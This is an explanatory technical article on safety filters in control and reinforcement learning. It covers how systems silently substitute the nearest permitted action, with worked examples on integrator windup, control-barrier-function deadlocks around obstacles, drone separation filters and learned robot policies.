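# Silently replacing an AI system's forbidden action with the nearest permitted one

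## What it means to substitute the nearest permitted action

Most machines that follow instructions have limits. A motor has a top speed, and a bank caps the amount a customer can withdraw. When a controller, a pilot or an AI model sends a command that exceeds a limit, the system can refuse it or carry out the nearest permitted action. Engineers often choose the nearest permitted action because it keeps the machine running. Many systems don't report that the result differed from the request.

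Suppose a software agent has to move 1,000 from a savings account into an empty payment account and then pay a supplier 1,000. The bank allows withdrawals of up to 500. Its software moves only 500 but reports success, so the agent pays the supplier. The payment account has an overdraft, so the payment goes through and leaves the account overdrawn by 500. Both transactions were within their limits. If the bank had returned an error at the first step, the agent could have stopped there.

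A few terms describe this and every later case. The *policy* is the rule, often a trained neural network, that picks an action from what the system observes. What the policy asks for is the *proposed action*, and what the system carries out is the *executed action*. The *permitted set* contains all actions that satisfy the constraint in the present situation, so it can change from one moment to the next. *Projection* replaces a forbidden proposal with the closest member of the permitted set. With squared distance as the measure, the rule is:

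executed action = the *a* in *A*(*s*) that minimises ‖*a* − *p*‖²

Here *p* is the proposed action, *s* is the situation, *A*(*s*) is the set of permitted actions, and the double bars stand for straight-line length. If the proposal is permitted, the smallest distance is zero and the system executes the proposal unchanged. In the bank example, *p* is 1,000 and the permitted set runs from 0 to 500, so the nearest permitted action is 500.

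The formula compares one action with another and leaves out the payment that follows. Projecting both steps together, with an added rule that the payment may not exceed the withdrawal, would give a withdrawal of 500 and a payment of 500. The account would end at zero with half the bill paid, which may or may not be useful to the supplier.

A stricter permitted set can take some account of the future. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 works on reinforcement learning (training a policy by reward) with hard safety guarantees. In its framework, an action is provably safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and offers another provably safe action. By induction, a system that starts in such a state can stay safe until the end of its task. The guarantee covers only what the safety rule covers. In the overdrawn case, a rule about the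 size of withdrawals is satisfied at every step because it doesn't include the balance.

### Nearest by which measure

Suppose a robot can move in any direction across a floor, and its policy proposes a velocity of (3, 4) metres per second, a heading of about 53 degrees. The motors allow at most 1 metre per second along each axis. Squared distance is a sum with one term per axis, so each axis can be treated separately, and reducing both numbers to 1 gives the nearest permitted velocity. This is called *clipping*, and it is a projection onto the box of permitted velocities. The robot executes (1, 1) and moves at 45 degrees instead of 53.

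Scaling multiplies the whole command by a single factor. Dividing (3, 4) by its larger component gives (0.75, 1), which is within both caps and still points at 53 degrees. If the cap of 1 applies to total speed instead, the factor is one fifth and the result is (0.6, 0.8), again at 53 degrees. Here scaling and projection give the same result, because the permitted set is a disc centred on the origin and the nearest point on a disc lies straight towards its centre.

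Under the per-axis caps they give different commands, and which is nearer depends on the measure of distance. By squared distance, (1, 1) is nearer to the proposal than (0.75, 1), at 13 against about 14.1. If distance means the largest change on any one axis, both commands tie at 3 with (0, 1), which sets the first axis to zero. A designer who cares about heading can weight squared error perpendicular to the requested direction a hundred times as heavily as squared error along it. The nearest permitted command is then about (0.78, 1), with a heading of 52 degrees.

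Control engineers have found drawbacks to both clipping and scaling. *Model Reference Adaptive Control of Systems with Gain Scheduled Reference Models* (2014) notes that clipping may not preserve a command's direction, which complicates stability analysis. To keep a flying robot moving in the intended direction, though with less strength, *Allocation for Omnidirectional Aerial Robots* (2024) scales all the actuator commands by the largest one. But *Sequential Action Control* (2017) points out that scaling shrinks every component even when only one exceeds its limit. Clipping changes a proposal of (0.5, 4) to (0.5, 1), while scaling changes it to (0.125, 1), even though the 0.5 was within its limit.

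Clipping each part of a movement command separately can change the path an ordinary robot takes. Nav2, a widely available navigation package for robots, clips forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate separately in its program *velocity_smoother.cpp* (2022). The default caps are 0.5 metres per second forward and 2.5 radians per second of turn. Suppose the planner's command is to move forward at 1 metre per second while turning at 1 radian per second, which traces a circle of 1 metre radius. The program halves the forward speed but leaves the turning rate unchanged, so the robot drives a circle of half the radius. Nav2's documentation page, *Velocity Smoother*, describes an option to adjust the components in proportion, but it is off by default and applies only to the acceleration limits.

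The nearest action is harder to define when actions are not numbers. Krasowski and colleagues warn that when a policy chooses from a list, it may be impossible to define a distance between actions. It isn't obvious whether "save a draft" or "send to a colleague" is closer to "send to the customer", and a system that substitutes one of them relies on its designer's decision about which is closer.

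### Other ways to handle a forbidden action

A *safety filter* is a component between the policy and the world that passes permitted actions and changes the others. A *shield* is a safety filter derived from a formal rule and a model of the world, usually for a finite list of actions. Projection is one of several ways to build a safety filter.

Masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy selects one. Suppose a policy gives action A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and A is forbidden. Masking deletes A and rescales the rest, so B gets 0.75 and C 0.25. Projection lets the policy select A, then replaces it with the nearest permitted action. If that action is C, the system executes C 70 percent of the time, even though the policy gave B three times the probability of C. In practice, masking requires the system to work out much of the permitted set at every step, whereas a projecting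 filter can let a permitted proposal through after a single check.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fallback arrangement, in which a monitor scores the risk, a fallback policy supplies a safe action, and an intervention rule decides when to use it. That safe action may have nothing to do with the one the system proposed. For example, if a driving policy proposes a left turn that is slightly too sharp, the fallback may brake fully instead.

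The system can also block the action and explain why, which leaves the next choice to the policy, or it can stop. The Nav2 program contains versions of both. When a velocity message contains an invalid number, the program discards the message and logs an error. The robot continues with the last valid command until one second has passed without a new one, and then the program sends zero velocity. Blocking a command to a moving machine therefore leaves some other action in effect, and someone has to choose that action.

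### Silence towards the policy, the operator and the overseer

A *silent substitution* is a change of action that the system does not report. It matters who is not told, because the same change can be hidden from the policy but visible to the person at the controls, or the other way round.

The bank's software did not report the substitution to the agent, so the agent chose its second action based on a false belief about the first. Silent substitution also affects learning. Cao and colleagues observe that a filter can turn many different unsafe proposals into the same executed action. The outcome is then the same whether the policy's proposal was slightly or very wrong, so the policy learns little about how to improve.

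The operator is the person who runs the system or depends on it while it runs, such as a driver, a pilot or an account holder. *Dependability* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa on fault-tolerant systems, describes redundant components that mask or correct faults before they become failures, and includes the instruction "Signal the problem to the user." Some limits alert the operator themselves. An aircraft's *soft limit* warns and resists the pilot but can be exceeded on purpose, whereas the pilot cannot exceed a *hard limit* while the protecting system is active.

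An *overseer*, such as an auditor, evaluator, regulator or supervising engineer, judges the system from outside. Overseers most need to know the *override rate*, the share of decisions in which the executed action differs from the proposed one. They cannot calculate it from records of executed actions alone. Two robots' logs may both show a steady 0.5 metres per second, even though one policy's proposed speed was 0.5 throughout and the other's was 5. Nav2 does not log its clipping, but the program receives commands on one channel and publishes the changed ones on another. Engineers can compare them by recording both channels, but whether they do so depends on habit.

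### Integrator windup

The effects of keeping a controller uninformed are easiest to measure in a PID controller, which *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely adopted type in industry. A PID controller computes its command from the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the error's rate of change. The accumulated error, called the integral, lets the controller remove small persistent errors. If a car on cruise control runs slightly slow on a gentle slope, the integral grows and the throttle opens until the car reaches the set speed. This works as long as the engine delivers what the controller commands.

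Cruise control cannot hold a car's set speed on a steep enough hill. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) simulates a car that should hold 20 metres per second and meets a 6-degree slope. The throttle can range from 0 to 1. The controller commands 0.5 times the speed error plus 0.1 times the accumulated error. On the hill, the command exceeds 1, but the applied throttle stays at 1.

In a simplified run with the same two factors, the accumulated part supplies the 0.17 of throttle that holds the car's speed on the flat. The car then climbs for 30 seconds at full throttle, 1 metre per second too slow. The accumulated part grows by 0.1 each second and reaches 3.17, and the commanded throttle reaches 3.67. When the road levels out and the car regains its set speed, the error is zero but the command is still above 3, so the throttle stays fully open and the car overshoots. Even with the car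 2 metres per second too fast, the command takes almost six more seconds to drop below 1, at which point the throttle starts to close.

This is *integrator windup*. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) already reviewed several ad hoc remedies for it. According to Calerga's teaching module *PID Windup*, it happens because the feedback loop between controller and machine is broken once the actuator reaches its limit. The controller keeps adjusting a command that no longer changes anything.

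The standard cure closes the loop again by giving the controller the difference between what it commanded and what the machine executed:

rate of change of accumulated error = error + *k* × (executed − commanded)

*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle, reverses the sign of that gap and calls it the "control deficiency". When the machine executes the command in full, the gap is zero and the controller behaves as before. With *k* at 20, as in Murray and Åström's simulation, the command in the 30-second climb would settle at 1.05, because 20 × (1 − 1.05) is −1, which cancels the error of 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2010) applies the same formula to a car on a 4.85-degree slope and finds that the overshoot disappears, because the command stays close to the limit and can respond as soon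 as the error changes sign. A cruder remedy in the same lecture is to stop accumulating error while the throttle is at its limit.

The correction can be too strong, so designers choose a moderate rate. In an exercise in Calerga's module, a brief measurement error wipes out the accumulated part and causes a large disturbance.

Left uncorrected, this fault can make an aircraft unstable. In *Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Operational Constraints*, Menner and Lavretsky (2026) of Boeing tested a simulated aircraft modelled on the F-4 Phantom II fighter. They limited the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, to 3 degrees either way and the rudder to 1 degree, then requested a roll rate of 20 degrees per second, which the aircraft could not reach within those limits. With plain clipping, every executed deflection was permitted, but the error kept accumulating and the aircraft became unstable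 before the integral could unwind. Their method changes the requested roll rate as well as the deflection commands, replacing the unreachable rate with one the aircraft can achieve. With this method, the simulated aircraft stayed under control.

In a second simulation by Menner and Lavretsky, of pitch control, clipping kept the elevator within its limits, but the aircraft still exceeded its limit on *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls. The clipping limits applied to the elevator's position but not to its effect on the aircraft. Menner and Lavretsky's method limits both, using a *control barrier function*, a measure of safety margin. The rate at which this margin is allowed to shrink determines which actions are permitted at each moment. Gusts could still briefly push the angle past its limit, and they advise setting the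 enforced limit well short of the physical one.

Feeding back the difference informs only the controller. A driver whose cruise control holds its speed on a steep hill may not know that the engine is at full throttle and has no power left for a steeper hill.

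## A robot that stops for good in front of an obstacle

Mobile robots often rely on a safety filter to avoid collisions. One widely used design is based on a control barrier function, the measure of safety margin that Menner and Lavretsky applied to a simulated aircraft. Such a filter can prevent every collision but leave the robot permanently stopped in front of an obstacle, even when there is a clear route to the goal on either side.

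### How the filter picks a velocity

The filter needs a number *h* that is positive outside the obstacle, zero on its edge and negative inside. It then limits how fast *h* may fall:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

The designer chooses the positive constant α. Far from the obstacle, *h* is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the obstacle's edge, *h* is zero and may not fall, so a robot that starts outside the obstacle stays outside.

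At every moment the filter works out how the proposed velocity would change *h*. If the change is within the limit, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise the filter projects it, which here takes one line of arithmetic:

executed = proposed + (shortfall / ‖*g*‖²) × *g*

The vector *g* is the gradient of *h*. It points in the direction *h* rises fastest, and its length is how steeply *h* rises in that direction. The shortfall is how far the proposed rate of change falls below the limit.

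Take a robot whose goal is the origin and whose policy steers straight at it, with a velocity equal to minus its position. An elliptical obstacle has its centre at (0, 3), a half-width of 3 metres and a half-height of 1. A suitable margin is

*h* = *x*²/9 + (*y* − 3)² − 1

and its gradient is (2*x*/9, 2(*y* − 3)). Let α be 1 per second. At (0, 5) the margin is 3 and the gradient is (0, 4). The policy proposes (0, −5), which would make *h* fall at 20 per second when the limit is 3. The shortfall is 17, the correction is 17/16 × (0, 4), and the robot executes (0, −0.75).

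The robot keeps slowing as it descends. After five seconds it is about a centimetre above (0, 4), the top of the ellipse. At the top, the margin is zero, the policy proposes (0, −4), and the correction is exactly (0, 4), so the filter removes the whole command and the robot stands still.

Telling the policy about the substitution would not help, because its proposal depends only on position. An integral term like the one in a cruise control would not help either, because it would push harder and harder straight down and the filter would remove all of that push. The override rate is 100 percent while the robot is stopped there.

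### When the resting point attracts

The robot can get stuck at the ellipse even if it isn't perfectly lined up with it, and a small disturbance won't free it. When the robot is on the upper edge a metre to the right, at about (1, 3.94), the policy proposes (−1, −3.94). The filter changes this to about (−0.53, 0.06), so the robot slides left, back towards (0, 4).

Two sideways effects compete near the top. The policy pulls the robot back towards the centre line at a speed of *x*. The filter pushes at right angles to the edge, with a speed of about 4 to cancel the descent. Where the edge curves, that push leans outwards, and its sideways part is 4*x* divided by the edge's radius of curvature, the radius of the circle that fits the edge best at that point. With *D* for the distance to the goal and *R* for the radius of curvature:

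sideways velocity ≈ −(1 − *D*/*R*) *x*

Nearby paths converge to the resting point when *R* is greater than *D*. At the top of an ellipse, *R* is the half-width squared divided by the half-height. Here *R* is 9 and *D* is 4, so the sideways velocity is −5*x*/9 and a small displacement halves about every 1.2 seconds.

If the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 around the same centre instead of an ellipse, its top is still at (0, 4), but *R* is now 1 and the sideways velocity is +3*x*. A sideways displacement of one centimetre grows to about 20 centimetres in a second, and the robot goes round the obstacle.

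The circle and the ellipse differ in how the distance to the goal changes along their edges. At an edge, the filter keeps only the part of the robot's velocity that runs along the edge, so the robot slides whichever way brings it nearer the goal. Leaving the top of the circle brings it nearer at once. To get round the ellipse, it would first have to move away from the goal, from a distance of 4 metres to about 4.37, and this policy never proposes that. The points farthest from the goal on the way round, at about (2.78, 3.38) and (−2.78, 3.38), are also resting points, but unstable ones. A robot on the upper edge between them slides back to the middle, and one beyond them continues to the goal.

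### What analysts have proved about these traps

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that such traps are a general hazard. They studied a method closely related to the filter above. It handles steering and safety in a single optimisation, which can relax the requirement to progress towards the goal but not the safety requirement. They proved that this method can create stable resting points away from the goal, even for a simple system with one convex obstacle.

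The obstacle in the simulation was a circle of radius 1.5 centered at (0, 3). By the curvature rule, the robot should not get stuck on a circle, but it did because the controller pulled six times as hard sideways as vertically. At the top of the circle, the outward push is 3 for every unit of sideways displacement, which would overcome the pull of 1 from a controller that pulled equally in both directions, but not this controller's pull of 6. A robot starting at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, also failed to reach the goal.

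In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that the type of filter in the worked example can have unwanted resting points only on the edge of the safe region. They also considered a robot moving in a plane around a single bounded obstacle, where each of these points is either stable or a saddle (a point that attracts along one line and repels along another). They proved that there is then always one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. The ellipse fits this count, with one stable point and two saddles, and so does the circle, with a single saddle.

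Writing *h* differently doesn't remove the trap. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) proved in *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* that every valid barrier function for the same safe region gives the same unwanted resting points. Changing α doesn't help either. With α at 10, the robot at (0, 5) executes its full proposal of (0, −5) and brakes later, but it comes to rest at the same place.

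Some traps also remain when the policy changes. Mestres and colleagues constructed a U-shaped obstacle and a system with a single control input for which a stable trap exists under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. They left open whether a nonlinear controller could avoid the trap. In three dimensions, a filtered system may never come to rest, as in another of their examples, where it circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle.

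### Remedies

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada proposed the first remedy when they described the problem. Their controller measures progress with a function whose contours are ovals. Near an obstacle, the modified version rotates the ovals so that the pull towards the goal never lines up with the push from the obstacle's edge. In simulation, every path they tested then reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) located all the possible resting points for a broad class of systems and proposed a different modified optimisation.

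Reis and Aguiar (2024) cover several obstacles at once in a later analysis, *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*. They point out a risk in an earlier method that broke deadlocks by slightly perturbing the safety constraints. If the robot is resting on an obstacle's edge at the time, the perturbation may let it into the obstacle.

Changing the policy or the filter's measure of distance is safer, because neither change alters the safety rule. In the worked example, (0, 4) is unstable only when the policy's sideways pull is weaker than the filter's outward push, which is 4/9 of the displacement. Cutting the pull to a quarter of its strength is enough, and a nudge then sends the robot round the ellipse. Weighting sideways changes of velocity less than 4/9 as heavily as vertical ones in the squared distance has the same effect.

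Chen, Mestres and colleagues automated this tuning in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026). Their program simulates many journeys, scores how close each one gets to the goal, and adjusts the policy, the distance measure and α together. In a test with five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular area, the initial design had three stable traps. After tuning, only unstable resting points remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled start. This is good evidence that tuning helps, though a trap could still exist between the sampled starts.

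Tuning cannot remove the last unstable point. Mestres and colleagues note that when the obstacle is bounded, no safe controller of the usual continuous kind can bring the robot to its goal from every starting point. The robot goes left around the obstacle from some starting points and right from others, but there is one between them from which it goes neither way and never reaches the goal.

### Two robots in each other's way

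Deadlock can also occur between robots. Suppose two robots try to swap places, one going from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) and the other the opposite way, while a filter keeps their centres at least 1 metre apart. They stop at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), each blocking the other.

The curvature rule also applies here if one robot's position is measured from the other. The forbidden zone is then a circle of radius 1 metre, and the relative position still has 5 metres to go. Because the radius is smaller than the remaining distance, the deadlock is unstable, and on an open floor a small sideways error lets the robots slide past each other. In a corridor too narrow for passing, they stay where they are until one backs up, an action that neither policy outputs.

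### Checking a whole backup plan

A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead than the barrier condition, which uses only the present rate of change. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, then searches for a backup plan from there, such as braking to a halt, that obeys every rule until the machine is somewhere it can safely remain. If there is such a plan, the machine takes the proposed action; otherwise, the filter searches for the first action closest to the proposed one that does leave a backup plan. The unused part of the latest backup plan is still available at the next step, so the machine always has a safe course as long as the filter's model is accurate.

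A predictive filter corrects a fault of filters that look only a short time ahead. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. A filter that only checks for contact within the next tenth of a second would let the car drive on until it was 1 metre from a wall. A predictive filter would make the car brake while 10 metres remain.

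The robot at (0, 4) gains nothing from this, because standing still is already a safe backup plan and zero velocity is still the permitted action closest to the proposal. As *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains, a filter that minimises the change to the present action does not account for how that change affects the rest of the task. To get round the ellipse, the system needs a policy or planner that takes account of progress over a longer period. *FAITH* supplies one by training the policy with the filter in place.

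Looking ahead also takes computing time, because the filter has to search for a plan at every step. The filter needs a model of the machine, and a poor choice of backup plan makes it overcautious. If braking is the only plan it checks, it will forbid any speed at which the car would have to swerve to avoid the obstacle.

Some recent filters use learned estimates of an action's consequences instead of simulating them. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a network to estimate the worst that would happen if a robot arm executed an action and then followed a learned safety policy. When the proposed action scores too low, their filter samples several alternatives, some from the safety policy and some close to the proposal, and executes the one nearest to the proposal that passes. This worked better overall than executing the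 first action from the safety policy. However, the filter can't guarantee safety, because the network's estimates can be wrong.

### When no action is permitted

Projection needs at least one permitted action. The robot on the floor always has one, because no margin shrinks while it stands still. Reis and Aguiar prove more generally that for a system that stays put when it receives no command, the filter's optimisation has a solution at every safe position, however many obstacles there are.

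Many machines can't stay put. If the car in the earlier example is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, every available action ends in a collision. The permitted set is empty, so projection has no nearest action to return. Someone has to decide beforehand what the car does in that case. Full braking is the sensible choice, since it cuts the speed at impact to about 4.5 metres per second.

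Zhang and colleagues built that decision into the filter. They trained it to minimise the change to the proposed action plus a heavily weighted penalty for predicted harm beyond the acceptable level. The filter therefore stays close to the proposed action when acceptable actions exist, and otherwise moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, because the penalty dominates.

The filter was tested on a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep clear of a person, represented by boxes. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the protected area. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. In a simulated walking task, the filtered robot stayed safe 99.95 percent of the time and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered robot's task score.

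### The guarantee held and the task failed

In the filter's defense, the robot at (0, 4) broke no safety rule. Reis and Aguiar separate safety, which means avoiding undesired situations, from liveness, which means eventually reaching the desired one. The filter was designed to ensure only safety, and it did. A person can restart a stopped robot but can't undo a collision. It would also be unfair to blame the filter for every failed journey, since no continuous controller can get around a bounded obstacle from every starting point.

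This defence is convincing for a slow robot on an open floor, but it depends on stopping being harmless, which isn't true when the robot blocks a fire exit. Where the robot stops also matters. The robot above the ellipse stops with no safety margin, and Reis and Aguiar warn that a stable trap may lie arbitrarily close to the unsafe region, which can force designers to add large margins.

A filtered system may also fail without stopping. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) finds that a single straight-line limit can make a stable linear system's motion grow without bound. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026), Kiss, Mestres and colleagues give the example of a simulated car with a filter that adjusts the steering to limit sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, to 2 degrees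 on one side.

The simulated car is stable at every speed without the filter. When the filter is on, the car always returns to straight driving at a speed of 10 metres per second, but above about 12.9 metres per second it may not. At 30 metres per second, a car with no sideslip recovers only if it is turning at a rate between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter steers harder and harder to hold the sideslip limit, and the car turns faster and faster. The guarantee still holds because the sideslip never exceeds 2 degrees, but the safety rule does not limit how fast the car may spin.

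## Drones whose learned manoeuvres were overridden one step at a time

The robot that stopped above the ellipse followed a simple policy of always steering straight at its goal. A policy trained by reward can learn manoeuvres that take many steps, and a filter that checks one step at a time may interrupt them. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared such a filter with one that changes the policy's inputs and leaves its actions alone. In a simulation of delivery drones with unreliable satellite positions, changing the inputs worked far better.

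In each simulated run, or episode, about 65 drones cruise at 20 metres per second on fixed routes that cross and merge. Every second, each drone's policy chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and each change is only 2.57 metres per second. Any pass closer than 100 metres counts as a near-collision. The training method, described in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), penalises closeness to other drones and changes of speed. It counts penalties many seconds ahead, so the policy has a reason to act early.

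Each drone finds its own position by satellite and broadcasts it to the others. The policy learned from accurate positions, but in the tests Zongo and Wei corrupted the positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and the speeds by up to 2 metres per second, always in the direction that hid danger. A severity setting between 0 and 1 determined how much of this error they applied.

### One worst-case picture, two uses

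Both designs begin with the same estimate of the traffic. The true severity is unknown during flight, so the designer assumes one. In this estimate, the software moves each pair of drones towards each other by the largest error that the assumed severity allows, and adjusts their speeds so that they approach faster. At an assumed severity of 0.7, each drone is moved by 42 metres, so a pair can appear up to 84 metres closer than reported.

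The action filter applies a barrier condition to this picture. Its safety margin for a pair of drones is

margin = *d*² − 100² − *w* × *d* × *c*

where *d* is the distance between them in metres, *c* is their closing speed, and *w* is a weight in seconds. The filter predicts the margin one second ahead for each of the three actions. An action passes if it keeps at least 80 percent of the present margin. The drone executes the passing action closest to the policy's proposal, or the least bad action if none passes.

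A larger weight makes the filter step in earlier. Suppose one drone follows another and gains on it at 10 metres per second. With accurate positions, the filter makes the follower slow down at a gap of about 187 metres if the weight is 5 seconds, and about 298 metres if it is 20 seconds. By slowing once a second, the follower could wait until the gap was about 115 metres and still stay outside the limit.

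The observation filter has no such test. It gives the policy the worst-case picture as if it were the real traffic, and the drone executes whatever action the policy chooses. The override rate is therefore always zero, even though the policy is working from altered data.

### What happened to the near-collisions

With the action filter, near-collisions and separation distances were statistically indistinguishable from those with no filter, whatever severity the designer assumed. But Zongo and Wei report that near-collisions varied with the weight. They were moderate at a weight of 1 second, approached the unfiltered rate at 10 and exceeded it at 20, although in the caption of their graph they write only that the rate at 20 approached the unfiltered one.

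At an assumed severity of 0.7, the observation filter reduced near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres.

| True severity | Near-collisions per episode, no filter | With the observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

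When positions were accurate, the observation filter raised the near-collision rate from 0.02 to 0.08. Each setting ran for 100 episodes, so this means roughly eight near-collisions instead of two, which could be chance. But Zongo and Wei saw the same kind of harm when they assumed the maximum severity, and they attribute it to false alarms. When they assumed a severity of only 0.1, the filter lost most of its benefit once the true severity reached 0.25.

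At least one action nearly always passed the action filter's test, so a lack of options did not cause its failure. The filter overrode fairly few decisions at assumed corruption severities up to 0.7. At 1.0, the most cautious setting, it overrode close to 100 percent of them when the true corruption was mild, with no gain in safety.

### Whether the overrides broke up manoeuvres

Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the policy had learned manoeuvres lasting many seconds and the one-step test broke them up. A simplified encounter shows how this could happen. Two drones fly at 20 metres per second towards a right-angled crossing, with A 400 metres from the crossing and B 500. If neither changes speed, they pass about 71 metres apart. If A speeds up four times in a row, it crosses well ahead of B and they pass about 188 metres apart.

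With accurate positions and a weight of 5 seconds, the filter permits all four of A's actions. With a weight of 20, it rejects speeding up, which increases the closing speed, and also rejects holding, so it slows A down. B runs the same filter, which slows B down too, and the same thing happens in the next second. Each correction would make sense if the other drone kept its speed, but because both slow down, A is still 100 metres nearer the crossing than B, and if they continue at equal speeds they will still pass 71 metres apart.

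The idea that overrides broke up learned manoeuvres fits the poor results at high weights, but it fits the rest of the data less well. At moderate settings the filter seldom intervened, which may be enough to explain why it made so little difference. And if breaking up manoeuvres were very harmful, near-collisions should have risen when the filter was overriding almost every action, but they did not. Zongo and Wei inferred the broken manoeuvres from measurements of near-collisions, separation and override rates, and did not report tracing any individual encounter.

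Another, simpler explanation for the observation filter's success is that it corrected the policy's information. At a true severity of 0.5, the corruption can make a pair of drones appear 60 metres further apart than they are. The filter moves their reported positions 84 metres closer, so the policy receives a gap that is 24 metres too small, which is a much safer error. Under the action filter, the policy still received the corrupted positions. The two filters therefore differed both in whether the policy chose the final action and in the information it received. Giving the policy the corrected positions and also filtering its actions would help to separate these effects.

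*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) tested short-sightedness on its own, using a hand-written controller and accurate positions. A simulated quadrotor had to fly past two spherical obstacles. One filter made the smallest possible correction at each step, while another planned 15 steps ahead under the same safety rule. Over 100 starting points, the step-by-step filter made more than twice as much total correction, measured as the sum of squared changes to the command (200.5 against 83.8). In one flight examined closely, it cleared the obstacles by 6 centimetres, compared with 22 for the planning filter. Every flight was safe and reached the goal. This suggests that one-step filters can make more correction than necessary without making flights unsafe, at least when a single aircraft flies around fixed obstacles.

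Looking further ahead also has drawbacks when the filter has to learn its predictions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports that a longer horizon helped simulated walking robots avoid short-sighted failures, but that too long a horizon made the filter overcautious and could lower the success rate.

### A weak filter and its certificate

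Zongo and Wei's result is good evidence against this particular action filter, but they do not conclude that filtering actions is ineffective in general. They designed the margin by hand, added the filter after training, and gave it only three coarse actions to choose from. They cite other work that got better results by training a policy and a learned safety margin together. They did not compare their designs with stronger filters, such as those that compute every state from which a collision is avoidable.

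They also point out that action filtering has an advantage, because a barrier condition can be used to prove that the executed actions keep the system safe whatever the policy proposes. The observation filter has no such proof, because its safety depends on how the policy responds to the altered picture. A regulator who requires a formal guarantee may therefore prefer the action filter despite its weaker results.

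That argument depends on the filter's assumptions holding in traffic, and here they apparently did not. An action that passed the test was nearly always available, yet near-collisions happened as often as without the filter. Two features of the test may explain this. First, it assumes that the other drone will keep its speed for the next second, although that drone is also making decisions. Second, the guarantee applies only if the margin starts at zero or above. Once the margin is negative, an action passes if it reduces the shortfall by a fifth, which may be too slow to prevent a near-collision.

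### Overrides that put a robot in unfamiliar states

A filter can also harm a learned policy by moving the robot somewhere its training did not cover. This risk is greatest for policies that imitate human demonstrations, because people usually record the demonstrations without a filter. The policy learns what to do along the demonstrated paths and may act unpredictably elsewhere.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compares two safety filters on a robot arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. The arm completed the task in 43 percent of runs with a barrier filter, which steered it away from the person's hand, and in 80 percent with a filter that only slowed or stopped it along its intended path. Plots of the arm's movements show that the barrier filter often pushed it outside the region covered by the demonstrations,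 where the policy struggled to recover. Slowing the arm did not have this effect, partly because the policy received camera images and joint angles but no speeds. In simulation, under the same ban on contact, the gap was wider, with success rates of 4 percent for the barrier filter and 69 percent for the other.

Braking along the path doesn't help when a fixed obstacle blocks it. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the path of a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. They used two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. A barrier filter prevented all the collisions, but one model's success rate fell from 30 to 5 percent on the sponge task and from 45 to 5 percent on the drawer task. The other model's success rate rose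 from 35 to 40 percent on the sponge task but fell from 70 to 40 percent on the drawer task.

Huang and colleagues then trained the models on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied routes to the goal. With the filter still on, success rose to between 65 and 90 percent. This is the most direct evidence that unfamiliar states were the problem, since the filter and the amount of data were unchanged. It is not conclusive, because the new demonstrations also taught the models to avoid obstacles. On the sponge task, the first model now avoided a collision in 65 to 80 percent of runs even with the filter off, so the filter probably had less to correct.

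The damage varies from one policy to another on the same machine. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot copy a reaching movement that passed through a protected zone around a basketball. The filter held the hand back, and the policy tried to correct the resulting tracking error by reaching forward again. Operators had to stop five of ten trials with one policy trained without the filter because the robot was thrashing violently, but they stopped none with another.

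Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied a game where four-legged robots try to cross each other's line, and added a filter to policies that had trained without one. Safety mostly improved, but the policies kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them. In the version with an attacker and a defender, one policy's win rate fell from 68.1 to 46.0 percent and its safety did not improve, though another policy's win rate rose from 22.3 to 30.6 percent.

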